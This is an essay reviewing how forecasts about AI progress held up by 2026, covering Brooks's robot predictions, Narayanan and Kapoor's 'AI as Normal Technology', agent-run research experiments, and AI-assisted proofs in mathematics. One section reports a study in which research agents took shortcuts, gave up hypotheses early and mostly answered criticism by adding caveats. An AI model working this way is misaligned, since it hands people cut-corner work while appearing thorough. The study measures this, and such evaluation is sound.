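| Forecast made in 2018 | Date | How things stood in 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Press and researchers move beyond the Turing test | Not before 2022 | Happened |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into recognisable patterns | Laboratory demonstration not before 2023, in use in 2025 | "I was too optimistic" |
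| A robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door | Demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No demonstration |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Demonstration not before 2026, on sale not before 2030 | No demonstration |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |

Brooks made his clearest concessions about capability in his comments on the first two forecasts. In 2023 he wrote that the performance of ChatGPT and similar systems, though inconsistent, "pushes way past the old comparisons", meaning the Turing test. He also granted that ChatGPT had met half of his forecast about conversation, because it didn't fall into recognisable patterns. But ChatGPT lacked a lasting memory, so he marked himself as too optimistic.

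Brooks's January 2026 scorecard has a section about rockets headed "What Has Surprised Me, And That I Missed 8 Years Ago". SpaceX had made 46 Falcon 9 launches when Brooks made his forecasts and 582 by the eighth review, and he writes that he "certainly did not foresee this volume of launches". This is a clear concession about speed, but he makes no such concession about language models.

### Brooks on language models, robots and hype

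Brooks's complaint about language models comes partly from using one. While he was adapting an old program of his to Apple's M1 chips, ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for calling functions that didn't exist, then apologised when he asked for the documentation. He concludes that a language model gives something that sounds like an answer. More training does not necessarily help, he says, but "boxing things in does", meaning surrounding the model with software that checks and restricts what it does. This is one of his five new forecasts for the decade to 2036, and he expects the companies that are best at such controls to win.

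He cites coding assistants as an example and grants "real progress" in that "high impact, but narrow use field". "Narrow" no longer fits, because general-purpose models were also solving open problems in mathematics before the end of the year.

The table supports Brooks much better on robots. He had seen no laboratory robot do anything like carrying a parcel up an unfamiliar staircase to a dark porch, which a nine-year-old can do. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Brooks has practical experience with robots, since one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. LeCun draws the same contrast, which neither man has had to withdraw, when he points out that models can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can.

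However, they disagree about the remedy. LeCun thinks a machine can learn how the world works largely from video, and allows that the world it learns about might be simulated. Brooks distinguishes a robot that responds to its surroundings from one that also has a body, with weight, momentum and a sense of things pushing back. He thinks current training methods ignore the body and turn robots into "just apps with legs and arms". He also mocks people who would learn world models from video games, since a game's code already contains a model of its world. If Brooks is right, even all the video on the internet would not teach a network to handle objects reliably.

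Rodney Brooks, after fifty years in the field, calls the present hype the craziest he has seen. In August 2026, he argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that research, hype, deployment and economic change run at very different speeds, and that people go wrong by jumping from one to another. He allows that progress can be very fast for a while. A technique that works in the laboratory often sets off a gold rush, with major improvements every six months or so. But he thinks language models took sixty years of research, and that reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale use. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. His examples show that other people have made that mistake, but they can't rule out a real exception.

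### A dated forecast and a dead end

Readers can dispute each grade in Brooks's table, but "no earlier than" forecasts favour a pessimist because they can fail only if the event comes early. Brooks is candid about this. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where he retired his long tables in mid-2026, he wrote that his dates for people on Mars now looked wildly optimistic, yet he expected to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. He also uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have happened early but not in the form people promised. He puts Waymo's driverless taxis there because remote staff can still step in to help them, which is a fair point but also protects his forecast.

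LeCun puts no date on his claim that language models are a "dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence, so they could improve for twenty years without refuting it. He is sure that machines will eventually reach that level by some other route. People can check his specific claims about the table, planning in new situations and the design of reasoning systems, and those have done badly. His examples from everyday life would make better forecasts if he dated them. He could, for instance, name a year before which no system built around a language model will learn to drive in twenty hours, as a 17-year-old can, or load a dishwasher it has never seen.

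Brooks, by contrast, has made five new forecasts that cover the whole decade to 2036 and don't give a year for any particular event. Of his 2018 forecasts about robots and AI, he counts seven as still open, the earliest dated 2030.

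## What do the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" say about the pace of progress?

Brooks warns against inferring the speed of economic change from the speed of research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, base their whole account of AI on the gap between the two. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay of some 15,000 words, *AI as Normal Technology*, which they are now expanding into a book. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed economies without escaping human control.

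The essay describes AI today, predicts its foreseeable future and prescribes how to treat it. Fast progress mainly counts against the prediction that transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They also predict little about how good the models will be in any given year, so nobody can score them the way Caplan scored himself.

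### From a better model to a changed profession

Narayanan and Kapoor use *invention* for new methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. *Innovation* is the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision to use one of those products, and *diffusion* is the wider process by which such decisions change a profession. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates the stages with legal research. A new version of a language model is an invention, and a research tool that runs on it is an innovation. Diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool.

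Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later divided diffusion as well. They separated the time users need to learn a tool from the time needed to change organisations and laws, which often requires many people to act together. A lawyer might learn the research tool in a few months. But the firm may bill by the hour and lose money when work goes faster, and a court may want a named person to answer for a false citation. A more capable model improves the product and perhaps makes it easier to learn, but it doesn't change how the firm bills or what the court requires. Their example of a stuck institution is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay does. They add that competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more, each has more to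 read and neither is better off.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with enthusiasts partly about what to measure. They distinguish the deployment of a capability from its diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. A company can deploy a new capability almost at once by adding it to a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use. But almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

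The figure for reasoning models turned out to be weak evidence of slow diffusion. GPT-5 introduced a switch that picks a suitable model automatically, and the authors themselves say that use of reasoning models then rose dramatically. Having to choose a model from a menu had been holding people back, and a redesign removed that obstacle in a day. The obstacles in medicine are harder to remove, because malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all restrain doctors, and a software update can't change them.

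### Why a breakthrough doesn't refute them

In the April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat highly consequential tasks separately from the rest because of the gap between capability and reliability. In February 2026, they and their colleague Stephan Rabanser published a paper on quantifying this gap for AI agents.

A made-up case shows why the gap slows things down. Suppose a hospital will let a program set drug doses by itself only if it makes a dangerous error in fewer than one prescription in 10,000. A run of *n* prescriptions without such an error shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The hospital therefore needs 30,000 prescriptions in a row without a dangerous error, which takes about ten months at 100 a day. The program may be safe from the start, but the hospital can't know that. If the developer replaces the model halfway through,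 the earlier prescriptions are weak evidence about the new one. A hundred hospitals could pool their cases and finish in three days, but someone would have to persuade them all to do it, and better AI doesn't make that task much easier.

None of this applies when mistakes are easy to spot and fix, and a tool can then spread as fast as people want to use it. A programmer who dislikes a change, for example, can undo it. The framework therefore allows for very quick adoption in some kinds of work and very slow adoption in others.

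It also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor did not welcome some of their new supporters. Interest in the essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. In their September guide, they told readers won over by this disappointment that they might not have understood the thesis. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. The core of the thesis, as they restate it, is that a long causal chain separates capability gains from their effects on society, and that people can intervene along the way. They grant that many readers find this nearly tautological, and call it "a very weak claim".

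The claim that AI's effects arrive through a series of stages predicts little about capabilities, so news about capabilities doesn't refute it. It is also consistent with those effects taking five years or thirty. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from their opponents in expecting them to take decades, and that prediction needs its own evidence about how long each stage is taking.

### What they had written about scaling

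Before "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor were better known for *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter and 2024 book about dubious and harmful uses of AI. In June 2024 they published "AI scaling myths" under the line "Scaling will run out. The question is when", according to their list of essays. That August they welcomed what they saw as AI companies' turn from "creating gods" to building products. In December, with Benedikt Ströbl, they published "Is AI progress slowing down?"

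The December essay appeared in the same month as o3's scores on ARC, which counted against the view that progress was slowing. The June claim has held up better, since developers did shift effort from pretraining towards reasoning training and extra computation. But like LeCun's "dead end", it has no date by which it must come true, and a reader who took it to mean that models would soon stop improving would have been badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor don't defend that reading. In 2025 they recalled having been sceptical when opinion about scaling swung sharply on almost no new information, and they said that their slow timelines didn't depend on capabilities hitting a wall. That took the question of whether progress was slowing out of their main argument.

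### What they concede

Narayanan and Kapoor write "We now realize that we were wrong" only once, about why AI adoption feels like a tsunami in a way that the personal computer never did. They had dismissed the feeling as a bias, on the theory that whatever change people are living through seems bigger than those they have already adjusted to. By September 2025 they thought it had a real cause. People who took up dial-up internet in the 1990s first balked at the price of a computer, then tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, and had some practice by the time they paid for it. A new chatbot capability reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it, even if the decision is usually no. Narayanan and Kapoor think that instant deployment has probably made diffusion "slightly faster", but they still deny that AI is spreading unusually fast.

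Narayanan and Kapoor also credit a rival forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, with getting the pace of progress right. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. In 2021 he had written a similar piece about 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They add that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as Kokotajlo admitted in a podcast discussion with one of them. They conclude that capabilities are easier to predict than consequences.

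Narayanan and Kapoor make their strongest statement about speed in their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe software engineering as the profession where AI's capabilities are furthest along and adoption has been "exceptionally rapid". This bears on the core of their theory, because adoption is the stage they expect to be slow. But the statement falls short of a concession about speed, because they don't say they had expected adoption there to be slower, and they go on to use the profession as evidence for their own view.

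On 9 July Narayanan gave an invited lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He said that he and Kapoor had been writing essays on how lawyers or journalists should adapt, but "perhaps ironically" the question had reached their own community first. In software engineering and AI research, he said, capabilities "are of course advancing very rapidly" (Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*). The "of course" suggests that he regards this as common ground, and he mentions no surprise. Accepting fast capability gains is not a change of mind for him or Kapoor. Later in the lecture he said "We're not AI skeptics", as the two had in 2025, when they placed their expectations for AI's effect on jobs towards the aggressive end of what economists predict.

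Their position on recursive self-improvement did change. In the September 2025 guide, they wrote that the thesis holds "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement". They judged the field to be "nowhere close" to it, and admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In Seoul ten months later, Narayanan made the exception part of his main claim, saying that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that comes through recursive self-improvement. He added that he was not very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

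### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

Those who expect such a discontinuity often begin with figures for automated work, such as those in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase that May, up from a low single-digit share before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

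Anthropic's figures cover writing code, which is only an early step towards an intelligence explosion. For one to follow, researchers must also be able to hand whole projects to agents, and the agents' results must advance the research so that the laboratory builds a better model sooner than it otherwise would. That model must then be enough better at research to bring its own successor sooner still, and nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, must slow the cycle down.

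Lines of code also measure output, which can grow without much progress. Narayanan and Kapoor called this the "production-progress paradox" in July 2025, when they asked whether AI might slow science. A laboratory can produce eight times as much code and get much less than eight times as much done, because people must still review the code and some of it does jobs that nobody would have given an engineer before. AI research may still have sped up, but the acceleration that Epoch AI found coincided with the reasoning models of 2024, before agents wrote most of anyone's code, so the surge in code at Anthropic can't have caused it.

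Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the work people still do limits the overall speedup. If agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. When agents do 90 per cent of the work a hundred times faster, the job goes about nine times faster. When they do 99 per cent, it goes about fifty times faster. The first result may reassure sceptics, but the second shows how much the speedup depends on the last few percentage points. The limit would disappear if agents learned to do the part of research that people still do.

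Narayanan and Kapoor offer software engineering as a precedent here. They argue that if AI suddenly replaced the people in a job once it passed some threshold of capability, this should have happened first in software engineering, where AI was most capable and spreading fastest. As of June 2026 it had not. That observation is fair, but the "won't" in the title is far stronger than the observation can justify. Coding agents had been on sale for little more than a year, and firms often take longer than that to reorganise around a tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor would themselves point out.

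### Two research questions handed to agents

In the summer of 2026 their team tested directly whether agents could take on a whole research project. In most earlier tests of AI doing AI research, agents tried to raise a score that a program could calculate. In others, papers written by AI went to conferences for blind review, which is a noisy measure. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

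In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They found two teams that had each submitted a paper to NeurIPS but not yet published it, and gave an agent the research question from each paper. The agent could not look up the answers because they weren't on the web. Each team, which had spent months on its question, then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

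One project was to investigate how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was to find a way to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has drifted from what the model was built for. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for graphics processors, its own computer and access to the open web. It could also ask other AI systems to review its drafts.

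Both papers failed: on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas got 2 and the other got 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed.

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their coauthors what they expected.

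| What the coauthors were asked to predict | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers give at least a weak accept | 30% (median) | No, both papers rejected |
| The agent finds something of interest to the original researchers | 60% (median) | Yes, a few minor findings |
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| The agent gets stuck in errors it cannot fix | 9 of 11 said yes | No |
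| The finished paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 said yes | Yes, both ran over the page limit |

The fourth row is surprising, and Kirgis and colleagues say outright that the coauthors were too pessimistic. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except one fault in OpenClaw, which people had to patch. The group also gave them an extra 24 hours and asked them to make their papers more readable. The results show that agents could do the engineering of AI research by 2026.

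The agents lacked judgement about the research. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but stopped after five. It got encouraging results from the first of three methods and dropped the other two. The other agent gave up each of its first hypotheses after a failed experiment and settled on a negative result 40 hours ahead of its plan. Neither spent even half of its credit, although both could see the balance and were encouraged to use it. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

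This gap between criticising and creating might help AI labs. A reviewer that can tell good research from bad could supply the reward in reasoning training, as a proof-checker does for mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues see the possibility but can't say whether their AI reviewers have that ability, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

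Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor had also taken a public position on what the experiment might find. The group took some precautions, such as publishing the reviews and most of the records. It also repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex program. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so OpenClaw alone can't explain them. The experiment still shows that the best publicly available agents of mid-2026, set up in two ordinary ways, could not complete these projects.

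It is unclear how long the finding will last. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within months because of a newer model and software that kept more of its reasoning. It seems that better software or further training could also reduce agents' poor use of time and credit. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and improved set-ups. They don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories resembles open-ended research. If most of it consists of raising measurable scores, agents may be able to speed up AI progress even if they can't write a good conference paper.

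### Does AI still belong with electricity?

Some objections to the framework are about its name. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that "normal" misleads readers into thinking they mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept the word to contrast their view with that of people who treat AI as an exception to everything known about technology. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, attacked the word from the opposite direction in November, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Others find it apt. Also in November, the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published Lee Vinsel's remark that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

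A more serious challenge is that the comparison with electricity has failed. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argued in September that only one fundamental disagreement remains, which is whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, and do it better. Electricity never looked likely to do that. Theahura also describes how this could happen. A developer pays people to let it record them doing whatever work it wants to automate, then trains the next model on the recordings. After so many successes, theahura thinks, the burden of proof should pass to anyone who says a particular ability will stay out of reach.

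The argument about the burden of proof is persuasive, given how many of the specific doubts published since 2022 have failed. But the disagreement extends beyond abilities. Narayanan had already given a counterexample in June 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Radiologists had embraced AI, and Narayanan knew of no task at which they still beat it, yet their number was growing. He suggested that economists' picture of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete. He said most people would deny that automating a set of well-defined tasks could automate their own job, and find the idea plausible only for jobs they don't know well.

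Radiology shows that capability on individual tasks doesn't remove a profession within a few years. It doesn't show what would happen if AI could also do the parts of the job that nobody had listed, which theahura expects it to learn. Both sides would then have to argue about rules and responsibility. A hospital might keep a radiologist because the law requires a signature, but a legislature can change the law. Here Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason to expect a delay, but not to expect it to last for decades.

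Scott Alexander, a blogger and another co-author of *AI 2027*, has challenged a narrower prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to bring human forecasters to the best possible score. They answered that their claim was not about biology, since people gain their abilities largely through tools, and that some of the error in any forecast is irreducible. For example, even a genius can't do better than guess red when a ball is drawn at random from a bag of 60 red and 40 blue. If trained teams are already close to that limit in politics, AI has little room to improve on them.

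An experiment could show how close the teams are. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect better AI to improve the human team, which weakens the prediction, because AI can hardly beat that team by much if the people may use the latest model. A fair test would have to specify in advance which tools the people may use and ask questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

### What would count against the framework

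Narayanan and Kapoor's July lecture and August experiment both came before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. Under the rule they set out in 2025, those results would add to the stock of inventions but would not yet have passed through the later stages. The results are also in the kind of research that a computer can check, where Kirgis and colleagues had already credited agents with beating experts.

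Other observations would also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case. An early one would be a good grade in a repeat of the shadow evaluation, because the present result is the best evidence for their view that open-ended research remains a bottleneck. Several good grades, on different kinds of questions, would suggest that the discontinuity Narayanan named in Seoul as the framework's exception is getting closer. A sharp fall in the number of software engineers would also count against the two, who have written that AI won't replace software engineers.

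The strongest direct evidence against the speed limits the essay describes would be hospitals, courts or insurers, where mistakes are serious, letting AI decide without supervision within a year or two of each new capability. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs, which puts Narayanan, Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu in a "patient" camp, raises the questions of when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and how strongly and quickly new jobs will be created. Their view would be seriously weakened only if AI became reliable at those tasks early and job creation was weak.

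Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system that reports when agents cross the capability thresholds for large effects in particular fields. They said that crossing those thresholds would put much more strain on their claims about other barriers. They also think that if their view is wrong, it will probably be wrong as a whole, because its parts depend on one another.

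Even some people who expect the discontinuity agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the present. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who forecasts superintelligence by 2030, has long argued that models lack learning abilities and that this limits what they can do at work (Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). One of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts can be checked soon. When the *AI 2027* authors asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They did not say by what measure. The forecast already looks wrong for mathematics but may be about right for hospitals.

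## Why did mathematicians and computer scientists say in 2026 that they had been wrong?

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades, and several mathematicians and computer scientists said they had misjudged the technology. Donald Knuth wrote in February that he would have to revise his opinions. David Bessis said in April that the timeline had stunned him, and Daniel Litt had conceded a bet by August. Scott Aaronson went furthest, writing in September that he had been wrong. All four spoke before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the proof can't explain why they changed their minds, but it does bear on whether they were right to.

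### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating water or air as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. For about 90 years, nobody could settle whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. Mathematicians call such a breakdown a singularity. Real fluids can't reach infinite speed, so a singularity would reveal a limit of the equations.

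In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about fluids. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force acting on it always stays smooth. C and D say that a singularity can form, and they allow a smooth outside force. A and C could both be true, because only C allows an outside force. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretches, and speeds up without limit as it shrinks.

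OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's system found the proof. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents, running on a new, unreleased model, to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents soon solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used OpenAI's Codex program to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that reached the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you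 ruin your career?*.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the strategy the agents used to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who build a singularity out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow driven by a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. For example, if each wave in a sum is half as high as the one before but has four times as many ripples, the total never rises above twice the height of the first wave. Yet each new wave is twice as steep as the last, so the sum is infinitely jagged. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained singularities with rough forces, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

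Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also been working on that step with AI for about a year. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force, although Buckmaster called the first version a model produced "the most horrendous I have ever read". OpenAI accepts that they proved that result first. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from work the two did using its models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked for Anthropic. Bubeck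 gives a different account of their conversations.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use a laboratory's tools on unpublished work. That question remains open, but the Madrid pair clearly deserve credit. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the announcement a milestone and said the solution follows a strategy closely related to the pair's.

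Some people also complained about what OpenAI had proved. Scientific American observed that many experts had imagined the problem without an outside force, and that some might call the solution a loophole. But the Clay Institute's own statement C allows an outside force, so the problem as set is solved. The written proof is less certain. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by three researchers who found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the 166 pages of prose are correct.

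### Hundreds of results, then the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October release involved much less human guidance. People chose the problems and supplied the literature, but most of the results came from a single prompt, without anyone coaching the model towards an answer. One count that Torres cites put the number of results at 377, while Leech and colleagues counted 372. In *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026), the mathematician Sarah Hart counted 722 papers and reported that much of the work seemed to be correct, "albeit appallingly written".

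Alpöge worked differently on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, roughly as if each number *x* had a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up those chances for the numbers up to a million gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted to, which for a million is 1,000.

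According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work from an easier version of the problem towards a setting where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and the 17.4 million lines of Lean, but no human-readable paper.

Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any such release. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step? The first question matters because a careless or dishonest definition can make a hard theorem trivial. If a file defined the relevant points so that none existed, the claim that they all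 lie on one line would automatically be true.

The people checking the proof worked through these questions within a day or so. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code. Several independently written checking programs accepted the proof, which makes a kernel bug very unlikely. Two comparison programs confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis already in mathlib.

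On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. The other proof, which nobody had read, was settled in a day.

### Donald Knuth and the three tours

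Nine months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a much smaller problem that Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had been working on for several weeks. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), his paper about the result, opens with the words "Shock! Shock!"

The problem starts with a cube of points, *m* along each edge, where each point has three coordinates from 0 to *m* − 1. Three arrows leave each point, each leading one step in a different direction, and a step off the far side leads back to the near side. Knuth wanted a rule that, for every *m* greater than 2, would divide all the arrows into three closed tours, each visiting every point exactly once. When *m* is 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, and each tour uses 27 arrows.

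Knuth had solved that smallest case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every *m* from 4 to 16, but they had no general rule. Stappers gave Claude the question in Knuth's wording and told it to record its progress after every experiment. It tried simple formulas, exhaustive search and random search. After its 25th round it noted that random search could find solutions but not a general construction, so it needed "pure math". In the 30th it returned to a solution that random search had found and noticed that the direction to take from each point depended on just one of the point's coordinates and the remainder when the sum of its coordinates was divided by *m*. In the 31st round, about an hour after the start, it had a program that worked for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

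For one of the three tours, the rule is this:

- If the remainder is 0, raise the first coordinate when the second is *m* − 1, and otherwise raise the third.
- If the remainder is *m* − 1, raise the third coordinate when the first is 0, and otherwise raise the second.
- For any other remainder, raise the third coordinate when the first is *m* − 1, and otherwise raise the second.

With *m* = 3, the tour can start at the point 022. The coordinates add up to 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Because the first coordinate isn't 2, the second goes up by one and wraps round to 0, giving 002. The next points are 000 and 001, and after 27 steps the tour is back at 022.

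Stappers tested Claude's program for every odd *m* up to 101, which made the rule very likely to be right. Knuth then proved it and showed that it is one of exactly 760 rules of the same general type that work for all odd *m*. Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, soon translated Knuth's proof into Lean.

Claude failed on the even numbers, and by the end it couldn't run its own programs correctly. Another friend of Knuth's, Ho Boon Suan, used one OpenAI model to find a rule for even numbers from 8 upwards. A newer OpenAI model then wrote a 14-page proof that he didn't have to edit. The note was first dated 28 February and its 6 March revision included these results, so within a week people had gone from proving the result themselves to asking a model for a proof.

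Knuth wrote that he would "have to revise my opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days", and called the episode a dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving. He doesn't say which opinions he meant, but he had published some three years earlier. In April 2023 Knuth (2023) had a graduate student put 20 questions to ChatGPT. He found the answers "extremely impressive" and thought the prose better than 99 per cent of what people write, but the content often fell short. ChatGPT said that Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* had 51 chapters and an epilogue, when it has 77 and no epilogue. It also got a question about binomial coefficients wrong, a subject on which Knuth is an authority. He remarked that studying "how to fake it" led to interesting problems, and praised a column by Gary Marcus on the dangers. He said he would leave such research to others and work on things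 that were "authentic and trustworthy".

In his 2026 note, Knuth concedes with evident surprise that a language model could solve a research problem, but he doesn't admit an error, because he had never predicted that it couldn't. The note does undercut his picture of a machine that mostly fakes it, because a fake rule would have failed one of Stappers's tests. His own plans haven't changed, and he ends the note by asking readers not to write to him about the subject, since he has to get back to his book.

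### A wager, and an argument about what mathematics is for

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, mocked predictions about AI in an online thread, writing that when people wanted to smell a flower, AI would smell it for them, and "it'll be the flower too". The discussion led him to bet against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. He had conceded the bet by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Like Caplan, he had stated his doubt in terms that someone else could hold him to, so his concession needs little interpretation.

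Bessis's concession is harder to classify. Bessis, a mathematician who left academic research to found a machine-learning company, wrote in April that part of him was happy about AI, part vindicated, part sad, and part "stunned by the timeline and accompanying frenzy" (Bessis (2026), *The fall of the theorem economy*). Being stunned by the timeline is a concession about speed, but he gives no earlier forecast to compare it with. Most of his essay argues that theorems were never a good measure of mathematics.

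David Bessis distinguishes official mathematics, the chain of formal deductions from axioms to theorems, from secret mathematics, the intuition that leads people to the right ideas. His example is a theorem from one of his own unpublished papers. Once he had the right definitions, the theorem was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing the language to express it. He later used one of those definitions to solve a well-known problem in his field, which made him famous among his peers. He calls the David Bessis who solved the problem "a social parasite" of the one who wrote the definitions.

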